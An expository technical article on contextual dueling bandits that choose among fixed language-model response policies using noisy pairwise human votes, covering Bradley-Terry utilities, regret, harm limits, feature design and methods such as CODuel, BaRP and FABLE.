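# Contextual bandits for choosing response policies from noisy human preferences

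## The learning problem and its basic terms

The operator of a language-model assistant can vary how it answers a question by changing the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), the persona, the model, or the decoding settings that control how the model samples words. One fixed way of producing answers is a *response policy*. The best response policy depends on the user and the question, and the operator rarely knows it beforehand. A *contextual bandit* is an algorithm that learns from use which response policy works best for which requests. For each request, it takes in some facts about the user and the question, picks a response policy, and gets feedback on the resulting answer.

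The term "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines can learn what each one pays only by playing it. An *arm* is any option whose value the learner discovers by trying it. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) defines the basic problem as one in which an agent repeatedly selects an arm from a predefined set and observes random feedback. Here each response policy is an arm. The *selector* is the algorithm that chooses among the policies, and the *context* is the information it has before choosing, which consists of features of the user and the request.

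Contextual bandits predate chatbots and were developed in recommendation. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) traces the contextual framework to Langford and Zhang in 2007 and cites Li and colleagues, whose 2010 LinUCB algorithm recommended news articles. In that work, the context described the reader, the articles were the arms, and a click was the feedback. A click gives feedback on one article at a time. Yue and colleagues (2012) proposed the *dueling bandit* for cases where the learner finds out only which of two options did better, and Dudík and colleagues added contexts in 2015. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) gives this history before applying dueling bandits to choosing among whole language models.

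### One round

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies a tutor with six personas, including a rigorous prover, a Socratic guide and a concise cheat-sheet. A language model simulates each student from a written profile, but the loop is the same one a live system would run.

1. A student asks a question. The selector receives the question, the student's choices so far, and a short list of features for each persona, all of which exist before any persona has written an answer.
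2. The selector picks two of the six personas.
3. Those two personas write their answers, and the student sees both. The other four write nothing, so the round costs two generations.
4. The student chooses the better answer.
5. The selector adds the choice to its log and revises its estimates of what this student likes.

When a student's session ends, its record also improves the selector's starting guess about the next student.

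Other papers define the context and arms differently. *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (2025) uses language models as the arms and an embedding of the query, a list of numbers that encodes its content, as the context. Nguyen and colleagues also use language models as arms, but they look for one model that a user will keep for an application, so the choice does not depend on the individual question.

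Step 2 is difficult because a vote on the prover and the Socratic guide carries no direct information about the cheat-sheet. In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer. Here the selector gets feedback only on what it showed, so its choices determine its data. If it always showed the response policies it currently rates highest, a few unlucky early votes could make it permanently stop showing a good one. It therefore has to show some response policies because their estimates are still uncertain, which is called *exploration*. In a live system, each exploratory answer goes to a real person who wanted help. Rules for how much to explore depend on how the selector turns votes into estimates.

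### What stays fixed

Companies that collect votes on pairs of answers mostly use them to fine-tune the model that writes the answers. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model, which predicts the answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model's weights to raise the predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Direct methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the pairs themselves.

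A selector does not change the response policies it chooses from. After a hundred thousand votes, the Socratic guide still has the same prompt and model weights, and writes the same sort of answer as on the first day. Only how often the selector uses it, and for which users, has changed. The selector can therefore do no better than the best response policy on the list for each request, but keeping the policies fixed also makes the learning task small. The tutoring study represents a student's taste with seven weights, one for each persona and one for a score of how well a persona suits the question.

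Keeping the response policies fixed also helps with safety. If the operator measures how often a response policy produces harmful answers for a given kind of user, that measurement stays useful while the selector learns, provided the provider does not swap the model behind the policy and users keep asking the same kinds of question. Fine-tuning the policy would make the measurement out of date.

Much of the theory uses individual responses, rather than response policies, as arms. Liu and colleagues treat the prompt as the context and every possible response as an arm, so the learner picks two texts to compare. Puech and colleagues point out that theoretical work on learning from human feedback commonly does the same. The mathematics carries over fairly easily to response policies, because many theorems only require each arm to have a known list of features. But the two settings differ in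 three ways. First, a catalogue of response policies has perhaps three or six arms, while the possible responses are practically endless. Second, the features of a response can come from its text, but those of a policy have to come from its specification and the question, before the text exists. Third, a response is fixed, while a policy with random sampling may answer the same question well one time and poorly the next. This last difference affects what votes mean, as explained below with the formula for them.

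The best-known deployed relative of such a selector is the router that OpenAI launched with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's explicit wishes. OpenAI said it trained the router continuously on signals including users' model switches, preference rates for responses and measured correctness. This setup has arms, a context and human feedback, but the announcement does not name the learning algorithm, so it is not evidence that the router used a contextual bandit. According to a note that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* dates to 11 December, OpenAI removed automatic switching for reasoning from the Free and Go plans. It was still an optional setting elsewhere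 in March and June 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that Business users still have the setting, but Plus and Pro users on the web no longer do and choose the level of thinking themselves.

### Votes and utilities

A system that shows one answer can ask for a *single-answer rating*, such as a thumb up or down or a number of stars. The system has to generate only one answer, and the user has to read only one. But people use scales differently, so three stars from a strict user may be higher praise than four from a generous one. With *dueling feedback*, the user sees two answers and says which is better. This mostly removes the effect of personal scales, because the same person judges both answers at the same moment. However, the system has to generate two answers, the user has to read both, and each round has two chances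 of showing something harmful.

To learn from votes the selector needs an assumption about where they come from. The usual one starts from a hidden number, the *utility* $u(x,a)$, which says how good response policy $a$ is in context $x$. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, then gives the chance that the user prefers $a$ to $b$:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(u(x,a) - u(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

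The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. If two answers have equal utility, a user is equally likely to pick either. The probability of picking the better answer rises to 55% for a difference of 0.2, 73% for a difference of 1, and 95% for a difference of 3. Only differences matter, so adding ten to every utility would not change the votes, and a utility of zero does not mean that an answer is useless. Larger differences make the votes more reliable. Puech and colleagues make this explicit by multiplying the difference by a constant $\beta$. Users nearly always pick the better answer when $\beta$ is large and choose almost at random when it is small. Nguyen and colleagues replace the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, which has a similar shape.

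The tutoring study gives a rough idea of how noisy such votes are in practice. Two of its authors each judged which answer the described student would prefer in 204 pairs, and they agreed on 69.6% of them. If every pair had the same utility difference and the two judged independently, this agreement would correspond to a difference of about 1.5. The comparison is loose because the judges were guessing at someone else's taste, and students choosing for themselves might be more or less consistent. Still, it suggests that a difference of 0.2 is small.

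Liu and colleagues call the Bradley-Terry model a standard assumption for human preferences. It is a strong assumption because the model gives each arm a single number, which rules out a user who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

When response policies produce random answers, a majority of voters can also prefer the policy with the lower average utility, because a vote doesn't record how much better the preferred answer was. Suppose that nine times out of ten, response policy B writes a slightly better answer than A, with a utility difference of 0.5, and the tenth time it writes a disastrous one, with a difference of −10. On average B is worse than A by 0.55. Yet if the formula holds for each pair of answers, B wins 62% of the votes in the nine good cases and almost none in the tenth, for a total of 56%. Puech and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each persona one answer per question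 and defining the persona's utility as the utility of that answer. A live system that samples a new answer each time can't do this. Applying the formula directly to response policies, as the example below does, assumes that the problem is small.

### Regret and harm rate

*Regret* is the total utility that users lose because the selector did not always use the best response policy for their context. Let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the two response policies shown in round $t$, and let $a_t^*$ be the best one for that round's context $x_t$. Over $T$ rounds,

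$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u(x_t,a_t^*) - \frac{u(x_t,a_t)+u(x_t,b_t)}{2}\right].$$

Each term in the regret is the best utility minus the average utility of the displayed pair. Liu and colleagues use this form under the Bradley-Terry model. When the system shows a single answer, the utility of its response policy replaces the average. Puech and colleagues add the two policies' gaps from the best utility instead of averaging them, so their regret is twice as large on the same utility scale. Other definitions measure the loss in win probabilities.

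The benchmark $a_t^*$ changes with the context, so a selector that always used the best single response policy for the whole population would still accumulate regret on users with different preferences. Learning succeeds when regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because the average regret per round then shrinks towards zero. To achieve this, the selector must be able to show the best response policy alone or in both positions. Puech and colleagues require two different personas in every round, so even a selector that knew each student's preferences perfectly would keep incurring regret from the second-best persona.

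Operators cannot observe regret directly because the utilities are hidden, so it is used in proofs and simulations. To compute it, Puech and colleagues had to fit Bradley-Terry scores to the choice probabilities of their simulated students.

Whether regret is the right score depends on who reads the answers. Liu and colleagues distinguish two situations. When an application serves the public while it learns, every response matters, and cumulative regret accounts for all of them. A laboratory that pays annotators mainly wants a good final result from few labels, and a bad answer shown to an annotator does little harm.

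The *harm rate* is the share of displayed responses that are harmful under a stated definition, and the *harm limit* is the largest harm rate the operator allows. Both are measured per response, so a round with two answers counts twice. Harm is separate from utility. A user may vote for a fluent answer without knowing that it contains dangerous advice.

### A running example

In this example, an assistant has three response policies. A answers directly, B explains step by step, and C answers cautiously. The operator has already deployed C and accepts its behavior, so C is the *fallback*, the response policy used when the operator cannot show that the others are safe enough. Users are experts or novices, and the selector knows which each user is. A terse answer that omits a warning does little harm to an expert, who already knows the risk, but more to a novice. The harm limit is 0.5% per displayed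 response. All numbers in the example are invented.

| Response policy | Utility, experts | Utility, novices | Harm rate, experts | Harm rate, novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (direct answer) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3% | 2% |
| B (step-by-step) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| C (cautious, already deployed) | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Experts should get A. Novices should get B, which has the highest utility for them and stays under the limit, while A exceeds the limit fourfold. Leaving C in place for everyone would be safe but would reduce utility by 1.0 for each expert request and 0.8 for each novice request. If half the requests came from experts and the selector ignored this context, A would average 0.8 in utility and B 0.5, so the selector would choose A for everyone. Novices would then get a response policy that is worse for them than B and five times as likely to harm them.

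The selector starts without the table. Among experts the votes separate A from B fairly fast, because a difference of 0.8 means that 69% of them prefer A. Among novices the difference between B and A is 0.2, and

$$P(B \succ A \mid \text{novice}) = \sigma(0.8-0.6) = \sigma(0.2) \approx 0.55.$$

How many novices must vote before the selector can trust that B is ahead? Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer that needs little more than independent votes. If $p$ is the true share of votes for B and $\hat p$ the observed share after $n$ votes, then

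$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The observed majority can point the wrong way only if $\hat p$ misses $p$ by at least the distance from 0.55 to one half, which before rounding is $\varepsilon = 0.0498$. Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.0498^2} \approx 740.$$

So it takes about 740 comparisons to establish the order of A and B among novices at 95% confidence. For a utility difference of 0.8, the same calculation gives about 50. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the inverse square of the utility difference, so near-ties need the most.

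In each of the 740 comparisons, a novice sees one answer from A. At a harm rate of 2%, A gives novices about 15 harmful answers, and B adds about three more. The harm limit would allow fewer than four in 740 responses.

Hoeffding's inequality overstates the number of votes needed. Under a normal approximation, the majority has a 95% chance of being correct after about 270 votes. By then, A would have produced five or six harmful answers, while the limit allows between one and two. A sharper bound shortens the learning period but doesn't change the harm rate during it.

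Minimizing regret does not discourage these comparisons. Showing a novice A and B together incurs a regret of $0.8 - 0.7 = 0.1$, compared with 0.4 for B with C and 0.5 for A with C. Because A with B has the lowest regret of any pair of different response policies, a selector built only to keep regret low will favour it while the order of the two is in doubt. Yet 1.2% of the responses in that pair are harmful, against 0.25% for B with C. About 50 votes on B with C are enough to show that novices prefer B to the fallback, with an expected 0.2 harmful answers from B. The comparisons of A with B take longer, cause more harm, and serve only to rank B against A, a response policy that novices should never get.

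Once the selector settles on B, the harm rate for novices falls to 0.4%, which is within the limit. The run would count as a success under a theorem about the selector's final choice or one about its total regret, which is only 74 after 740 comparisons. But novices received the fifteen harmful answers before the selector settled on B, so protecting them requires a constraint that applies during learning, either to each choice or to a total over many choices.

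## How the selector represents users and response policies

The 740 comparisons in the running example settle one question about one kind of user. Learning about every combination of user, question and response policy separately would take too many comparisons, so the selector has to apply what it learns from a vote in one situation to others. To do this, it needs a numerical description of each situation and a rule that converts the description into a utility.

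### Features and linear utility

A *feature map* $\phi(x,a)$ turns a context $x$ and a response policy $a$ into a list of $d$ numbers. Much of the work on contextual dueling bandits then assumes that utility is a weighted sum of these numbers:

$$u(x,a) = \theta^\top \phi(x,a) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \theta_j\,\phi_j(x,a).$$

The selector knows $\phi$ and has to learn the weights $\theta$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a vote for $a$ over $b$ becomes

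$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(\theta^\top[\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,b)]\big),$$

so learning from votes amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors. Each vote carries information about every weight whose feature differs between the two response policies, and the same weights apply to other users and questions. The assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because only the weights have to enter linearly. The features themselves can be products, or the output of a neural network.

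But anything that is the same in both vectors drops out of the difference. In the running example, let $e$ be 1 for an expert and 0 for a novice, and let C be the reference, with a utility of zero. An obvious feature map has one indicator for A, one for B, and the user feature:

$$\phi(x,a) = (1_A,\; 1_B,\; e).$$

An expert's utility is then $\theta_A+\theta_e$ for A and $\theta_B+\theta_e$ for B. The expertise term $\theta_e$ cancels in the difference, leaving $\theta_A-\theta_B$, the same as for a novice. The selector therefore cannot use expertise to choose between A and B, even though expertise is one of its inputs. If experts and novices cast equally many votes on A against B, A wins 57% of them, and the selector estimates that A's utility is about 0.28 higher than B's for every user.

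The remedy is to multiply the user feature by the policy features:

$$\phi(x,a) = (1_A,\; 1_B,\; e\,1_A,\; e\,1_B), \qquad \theta = (0.6,\; 0.8,\; 0.4,\; -0.6).$$

These four weights reproduce all six utilities in the example. The difference between A and B is now $-0.2+e$, which is $-0.2$ for novices and $0.8$ for experts. An *interaction* is a feature that multiplies a property of the user or question by a property of the response policy. Without interactions, the context has no effect on the choice.

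Interactions between user features and response policies multiply the number of weights. With one policy as the reference, six response policies and twenty user features need 105 weights. An operator can reduce this number by describing each response policy through a few properties, such as its length or whether it asks questions, and interacting the user features with those properties instead. A new response policy with familiar properties then starts with an estimate. This works only if the chosen properties are the ones that affect users' preferences.

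### Describing a response policy

A selector can fail to improve even when its descriptions of the language models seem sensible. In *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback*, Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama took five topics from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and invented five language models, each an expert in one topic. They encoded the questions with a strong general-purpose embedding model from OpenAI. They described each language model either by embedding a short text about its strengths or by averaging the embeddings of sample questions from its topic. With both descriptions, regret rose almost linearly over 595 test questions, so the selector was still choosing about as badly at the end as at the start. The regret curve flattened when they used a much smaller open embedding model that they had fine-tuned on ten sample questions per topic.

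The resulting method is called *category-calibrated fine-tuning*. Its main test used RouterBench, a collection of more than 405,000 stored answers from eleven language models on seven benchmarks.

1. Treat each benchmark as a category and take five sample queries from each. These 35 queries stay out of the test.
2. Fine-tune a small text-embedding model so that queries from the same category get similar embeddings and queries from different categories get dissimilar ones.
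3. Average the sample embeddings in each category $m$ to get a category embedding $\xi_m$.
4. Give each language model $k$ a score $s_{k,m}$ in each category, equal to its performance minus 0.05 times its cost. Keep the score if it is among the top three in that category, and otherwise set it to zero.
5. Mix the category embeddings in proportion to the exponentials of the scores, which gives the model embedding

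$$a_k = \sum_m w_{k,m}\,\xi_m, \qquad w_{k,m} = \frac{e^{s_{k,m}}}{\sum_{m'} e^{s_{k,m'}}}.$$

6. Append the model's performance and cost figures, multiply the query embedding and the model embedding coordinate by coordinate, and normalize the result. This is $\phi(x,a_k)$.

The last step supplies the interactions. The researchers also tried adding the two embeddings, but multiplying them worked better. Based on the algebra above, this is probably because a query embedding added to every model embedding cancels out when models are compared, apart from the effect of normalization.

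Three variants change how the scores become weights. One uses performance alone, one keeps all the cost-adjusted scores, and one gives equal weight to every category in which the model ranks in the top three. Chiang and colleagues found that dropping the weaker scores lowered regret. Based on their published scores, keeping all the scores gives Yi 34B and the much weaker Mistral 7B nearly the same mixture, with weights that differ by at most about two percentage points, because exponentials of numbers between 0 and 1 are similar in size. Keeping only the top-three scores increases the largest difference to about seven points.

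The paper plots regret without tabulating it, so the methods can be compared only by the order of their curves, each averaged over five runs. On RouterBench, the fine-tuned embeddings beat the same embeddings without fine-tuning. The versions restricted to each model's strengths also beat OpenAI's general-purpose embedding, and their curves leveled off. However, the test favors the method because the researchers simulated the votes from the same performance figures they had appended to the model embeddings, so the selector's features contained the utilities it had to learn.

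A harder test excluded all information about ARC, a benchmark of science questions, from the construction. The selector first handled 300 queries from five other benchmarks, then 420 queries, of which 120 came from ARC and the rest were of familiar kinds. The fine-tuned embeddings still gave lower regret than OpenAI's. Surprisingly, access to the ARC figures did not always improve the results.

MixInstruct, a set of instruction-following examples, has no category labels. No single model is a good default for it, because even the most frequent winner, Vicuna, ranks first on only 21% of the examples. The researchers described each model by the average embedding of sample queries on which it ranked first, which in effect weights the unlabeled categories by how often the model wins in them. This again led to lower regret than the general-purpose embedding. ChatGPT made the underlying comparisons,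 and no human voted in any of these experiments. The results support the fairly narrow claim that a linear selector needs embeddings that capture differences between the models, but they provide little evidence about differences between people.

### One model for all, one for each user, or a shared prior

Users with the same question can want different answers. In a *pooled* model, the selector learns one $\theta$ for everybody and can distinguish users only through features in $\phi$. Every vote improves the same estimate, but the selector averages over differences in taste that the features miss. In a *per-user* model, each user $i$ has separate weights $\theta_i$, which is equivalent to interacting the user's identity with every policy feature. This model can represent any taste that the policy features can express, but the selector must learn each new user's weights from scratch.

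A *shared prior* also gives each user separate weights, but treats them as draws from a population. The selector estimates that population from earlier users and uses the estimate as its starting belief about the next user. In the running example, suppose the selector isn't told which users are experts, but has learned from earlier votes that there are two equally common types and what each prefers. One vote for A over B moves the odds from even to about three to two in favor of an expert. On average, about 25 votes bring the odds to 19 to 1 for the correct type. The Hoeffding calculation, which ignores the population, required 50 votes from experts and 740 from novices. The shared prior needs fewer because the selector only has to distinguish between two types. It would still classify a user of a third type as an expert or a novice, and after enough votes it could become confident in that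 wrong classification.

Clustering is a compromise between pooling all users' votes and fitting a separate model for each user. COLDB, an algorithm that Wang and colleagues published in 2025, groups users with similar estimated preferences and pools the votes within each group. It was designed for returning users and works best if people fall into groups.

### Learning a student's taste in 24 questions

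Puech and colleagues compared these approaches on TutorDuel, the benchmark behind the tutoring example in the previous section. Each simulated student asks 24 questions and never returns. Each test run has 350 students, and the selector has no preference data when the first one arrives.

Six of a student's seven weights represent how much the student likes each persona, regardless of the question. The seventh represents how strongly the student's preference depends on how well a persona's style suits the question. An inexpensive rating model scores this fit by reading the question and short descriptions of the six styles, then estimating which style would serve the request worst. The features exclude the student's profile, so the selector can learn about the student only from votes.

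The language model gpt-6-luna plays the students. It chooses between each pair of answers 16 times, covering both display orders and both ways of labeling the answers A and B. The researchers turn these choices into a probability and draw each vote from it. They test three groups of students on topics not used in development. Students in the first group share eight new hand-written profiles. In the second, Composite, each of the 350 students has a different combination of seven traits, such as explanation style and preferred length. For the third, Quirky, the researchers draw 350 students in a similar way and give each one two personal quirks, such as a dislike of numbered lists.

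Their selector, CODuel, runs two learners side by side. A *no-transfer learner* fits a Bayesian logistic regression to the current student's votes alone. A *population learner* starts from a prior that the system refits after every session. After $n$ sessions the prior is

$$\Pi_n = \lambda_n\,\mathcal{N}(0,v_0 I) + (1-\lambda_n)\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_k,\Sigma_k), \qquad \lambda_n \ge \frac{20}{20+n}.$$

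The sum is a mixture of bell-shaped components, each centered on a recurring pattern of taste $\mu_k$ with its own spread $\Sigma_k$. The broad component, with weight $\lambda_n$, allows for a student whose tastes differ from those of all earlier students. Its minimum weight is 50% after 20 sessions and falls to 10% after 180. During a session, each vote updates the estimate in every component and shifts weight towards the components that predicted the vote well. CODuel also uses the completed sessions to correct the rating model's scores.

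The population learner picks pairs with a *lookahead rule*. If $h$ questions remain in the session after this one, it minimizes

$$J(p,p') = \bar r(p,p') + h\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[\bar r_{\text{later}}(y)\big].$$

Here $\bar r(p,p')$ is the estimated regret of showing personas $p$ and $p'$ now, and $\bar r_{\text{later}}(y)$ is the estimated regret per later question if the student votes $y$ and the selector then shows the pairs that look best. The rule approximates future questions with 16 recent ones. It can choose a slightly worse pair if the selector would learn from the vote what kind of student is voting. On the last question, it chooses the pair with the lowest $\bar r(p,p')$.

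An *evidence gate* protects students from a misleading prior. The population learner and the no-transfer learner both predict each vote before it arrives. The population learner may choose the pairs only after at least eight completed sessions, and only while its average predictive advantage over the no-transfer learner exceeds half a standard error. Otherwise the no-transfer learner chooses them.

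Puech and colleagues first subtract the regret that comes from having to show two different personas. They then report how much of the remaining regret each method removes, as a percentage of the remaining regret from random pairs. Random pairs score 0, and a method would have to choose the two best personas on every question to score 100.

| Method | What it shares across students | Eight new profiles | Composite | Quirky |
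|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed pair | the same two personas for everyone | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| RUCB | one pooled table of preferences | 17 | 32 | 34 |
| CODuel without transfer | nothing | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| CoLSTIM | nothing | 33 | 28 | 28 |
| COLDB | votes within each cluster | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| HierTS | the average taste | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| CODuel | the distribution of tastes | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Per-user oracle | nothing; best weights chosen in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

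CODuel performs best in all three groups, but sharing information across users does not always help. On the eight new profiles, COLDB and HierTS do worse than CoLSTIM, a per-user algorithm covered in the next section. These profiles differ more from one another than the other students do. Shared tastes account for 7% of the variation in their utilities, compared with 13% in the other two groups, so a prior built around the average student moves estimates away from the true values.

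In the researchers' ablations, removing the population model raises excess regret by 29% to 31%. Replacing the mixture with a single cloud makes no measurable difference if the system learns the cloud's spread as well as its center. Lookahead lowers excess regret by 0.5% compared with always choosing the pair that looks best, a difference within noise. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning how much students vary and in which directions, and a simpler version of CODuel might do as well.

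The oracle uses the same features as CODuel but starts with the best seven weights for each student. It scores 36 to 37 points higher, largely because CODuel has to learn from a few noisy votes. The oracle still falls 15 to 19 points short of 100 because the seven features can't capture question-specific preferences, including some inconsistency in the simulated student, which tends to favour whichever answer it sees first.

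The evidence for the gate is weaker. In a numerical simulation where users had nothing in common, CODuel without the gate had 13% more excess regret than the no-transfer learner, and with the gate the two were about equal. But in a second control, where the researchers scrambled the persona labels separately for each student, CODuel did no measurable harm even without the gate.

How far these results can be trusted depends on the simulated students. On pairs that two of the researchers had judged, gpt-6-luna's choices matched theirs 74.0% and 73.0% of the time, slightly more often than the two matched each other. The average difference was 3.9 points (confidence interval −2.5 to 10.0), so the model is about as good as a second reader at predicting what a described student would prefer. Where the two researchers agreed, the model's choice matched theirs in 119 of 142 cases. However, one of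 the researchers had written the student profiles. When the benchmark was repeated with a different model as the judge, CODuel scored 53 to 59 and again came first. This makes it less likely that its lead is an artifact of one judge, but it can't show that real students behave like either model. Puech and colleagues prove no regret bound for CODuel and don't guarantee that the gate prevents harmful transfer, so the case for CODuel is entirely empirical.

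### Users who state what they want

A selector can also ask. BaRP, the router in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, takes two weights from the user or operator, $w^q$ for quality and $w^c$ for cost, which add up to 1. These go into the context beside the prompt. If the chosen language model's answer has quality $q$ and costs $c$, the reward is

$$r = w^q q - w^c \min(c/\tau,\,1),$$

where $\tau$ is a cap that puts cost on the same scale as quality. A small neural network reads an embedding of the prompt and an encoding of the two weights, and outputs a probability for each language model. The researchers trained it on benchmark logs. They drew the weights at random for each example and revealed only the chosen model's result, as in a live system. Afterwards a user can change the weights without any retraining.

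BaRP averaged 73.6% on five familiar tasks, compared with 70.9% for always using the largest model and 65.4% for GraphRouter, a router trained with every model's result on every prompt. On three unfamiliar tasks, BaRP scored 66.1% and the largest model scored 64.5%. Across all eight tasks, BaRP cost half as much as GraphRouter. Raising the cost weight from 0.2 to 0.8 cut average spending by about four fifths but also reduced quality somewhat.

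With equal weights on quality and cost, standard linear bandit algorithms scored 62% to 66%, against 74% for BaRP. The paper attributes the gap to the algorithms' linear assumptions. But BaRP with a linear final layer also scored 74%, so those assumptions can't be the whole explanation, and the training method probably matters more. No users took part, and the weights were uniformly random, so they don't show what people would ask for.

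A selector can also start from a user's stated preferences and correct them with later feedback. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with FABLE, a selector for *agents*, language-model systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Each arm combines three decisions: how much of the conversation to use as memory, whether to verify or ask for missing information, and whether to answer directly, concisely or with guidance. The main experiment has 18 such combinations. The feature map has entries for each decision, for pairs of decisions, and for each decision's interaction with the context, so a bad reaction to one unnecessary question lowers the estimate for every combination that includes asking for missing information. Feedback is a single score for the whole interaction.

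FABLE keeps separate weights for each user and shares nothing between them. It starts with a fixed formula for the value and cost of each combination and learns only how each user departs from it. Answers to an initial questionnaire set the starting weights, but with limited confidence, so that the user's behavior can override them. Before any exploration, the surrounding system removes combinations that the user's permissions or the available tools rule out. Jin and colleagues apply this *feasible set* first because an over-optimistic estimate could outweigh a prohibition written as a large cost. FABLE does not learn this set. If its linear model holds, its regret against the best permitted choice grows no faster than $d^{3/2}\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

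FABLE was tested on simulated customer service in four industries, with one synthetic preference: users wanted either brief answers or guided explanations. Compared with the same agent without FABLE, a score for matching that preference rose by 0.281 on a scale from 0 to 1 (confidence interval 0.210 to 0.354). Task success rose by 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero. With a preference this simple, a frozen version that had the questionnaire but never learned from feedback achieved about nine tenths of the gain in matching, and online learning added 0.024.

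### When a relevant trait is missing

Suppose the assistant in the running example can't tell experts from novices and has no way to ask. With equal numbers of each, A still has the highest average utility, but its average harm rate is 1.15%, so the 0.5% harm limit rules it out for everyone. B is the best remaining choice. Experts' utility drops from 1.0 to 0.2, and the overall average drops from 0.9 to 0.5. More votes will not recover the loss, because a pooled selector has no feature that separates the two groups.

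The result is worse when novices are rare. If nine users in ten are experts, A's average harm rate is 0.47%, which is within the limit, so the selector gives A to everyone, including the novices, for whom it is harmful 2% of the time. The mistake doesn't show up as regret if regret is measured against the best response policy for the context the selector can observe, because A is the correct choice by that standard.

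Separate weights or a shared prior can recover part of a missing trait from a user's votes. But in the earlier calculation, the 25 votes needed to identify a novice all involve an answer from A, which results in about one harmful answer for every two novices. Votes also carry information about a trait only if it affects what people prefer. A novice who doesn't notice that a warning is missing may vote exactly as an expert would, and the selector then can't distinguish the two, however much preference data it has.

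## Estimating preferences and choosing the next pair

Once the operator has chosen the features, the selector uses the votes so far to estimate the feature weights and their uncertainty in each round, then picks the two response policies to show next. Most of the literature uses roughly the same regression for the estimates, but the rules for picking a pair vary a good deal.

### From votes to weights

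In round $s$, let $z_s=\phi(x_s,a_s)-\phi(x_s,b_s)$ be the difference between the features of the two displayed response policies. Let $o_s$ be 1 if the user preferred $a_s$ and 0 if the user preferred $b_s$. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, fit the weights by regularized logistic regression:

$$\hat\theta_t=\arg\min_{\|\theta\|\le S}\;\sum_{s<t}\ell_s(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2,\qquad \ell_s(\theta)=\log\big(1+e^{z_s^\top\theta}\big)-o_s\,z_s^\top\theta.$$

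The term $\ell_s(\theta)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability of the user's vote under the weights $\theta$, so it is small when the weights predicted the vote well. The operator has to know or guess the constant $S$, an upper limit on the length of the weight vector.

The penalty $\lambda$ matters most at the start. If ten novices compare A with B and all ten prefer B, a larger utility difference always fits the votes better, so with neither the penalty nor the limit $S$, the estimate would grow without bound. With $\lambda=1$, and $S$ large enough not to constrain the estimate, the estimated difference is about 2.1. This is still far above the true difference of 0.2, but later votes can correct it.

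Refitting on the whole history after every vote becomes slow as votes accumulate. In *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022) also tried a single gradient step per vote. Regret in their simulations was about the same as with full refitting, but their proofs don't cover this shortcut.

The selector also needs to know which utility differences the votes have pinned down. It keeps track of this in the *design matrix*

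$$V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}z_s z_s^\top,$$

and measures the uncertainty about a pair by its *width*,

$$w_t(a,b)=\sqrt{z^\top V_t^{-1}z},\qquad z=\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,b).$$

The width is small when earlier pairs have repeatedly tested the same feature difference. It depends only on which pairs the selector has shown, not on which responses won, so the selector can compute how informative a pair would be before anyone votes on it.

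Suppose 100 novices compare A with B and nobody compares either with C. With $\lambda=1$, the width for A against B falls from 1.41 to 0.10. The width for A against C falls only from 1 to 0.71, and any number of further votes on A against B would barely lower it.

Deb and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights $\theta$ satisfy the following inequality in every round:

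$$\|\hat\theta_t-\theta\|_{V_t}\le\beta_t,\qquad \beta_t=\frac{1}{\kappa}\left[\frac12\sqrt{d\log\Big(1+\frac{4L^2(t-1)}{\lambda d}\Big)+2\log\frac1\delta}+\sqrt{\lambda}\,S\right].$$

Here $\|v\|_{V}$ stands for $\sqrt{v^\top V v}$, and $L$ is the maximum length of a feature vector. The weights that satisfy the inequality form the *confidence ellipsoid*, which is narrow in directions that the votes have tested often. The error in the estimated utility difference between $a$ and $b$ is at most the ellipsoid's radius $\beta_t$ times the width $w_t(a,b)$.

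The factor $1/\kappa$ appears because the selector uses the logistic curve to convert win rates, estimated from votes, into utility differences. The constant $\kappa$ is the curve's smallest slope over the possible utility differences. Near a tie the slope is 0.25, so an error of one percentage point in the win rate shifts the estimated difference by 0.04. At a difference of 3 the slope is 0.045, and the same error shifts the estimate by 0.22. The radius uses $\kappa$ for every pair, including those that are nearly tied.

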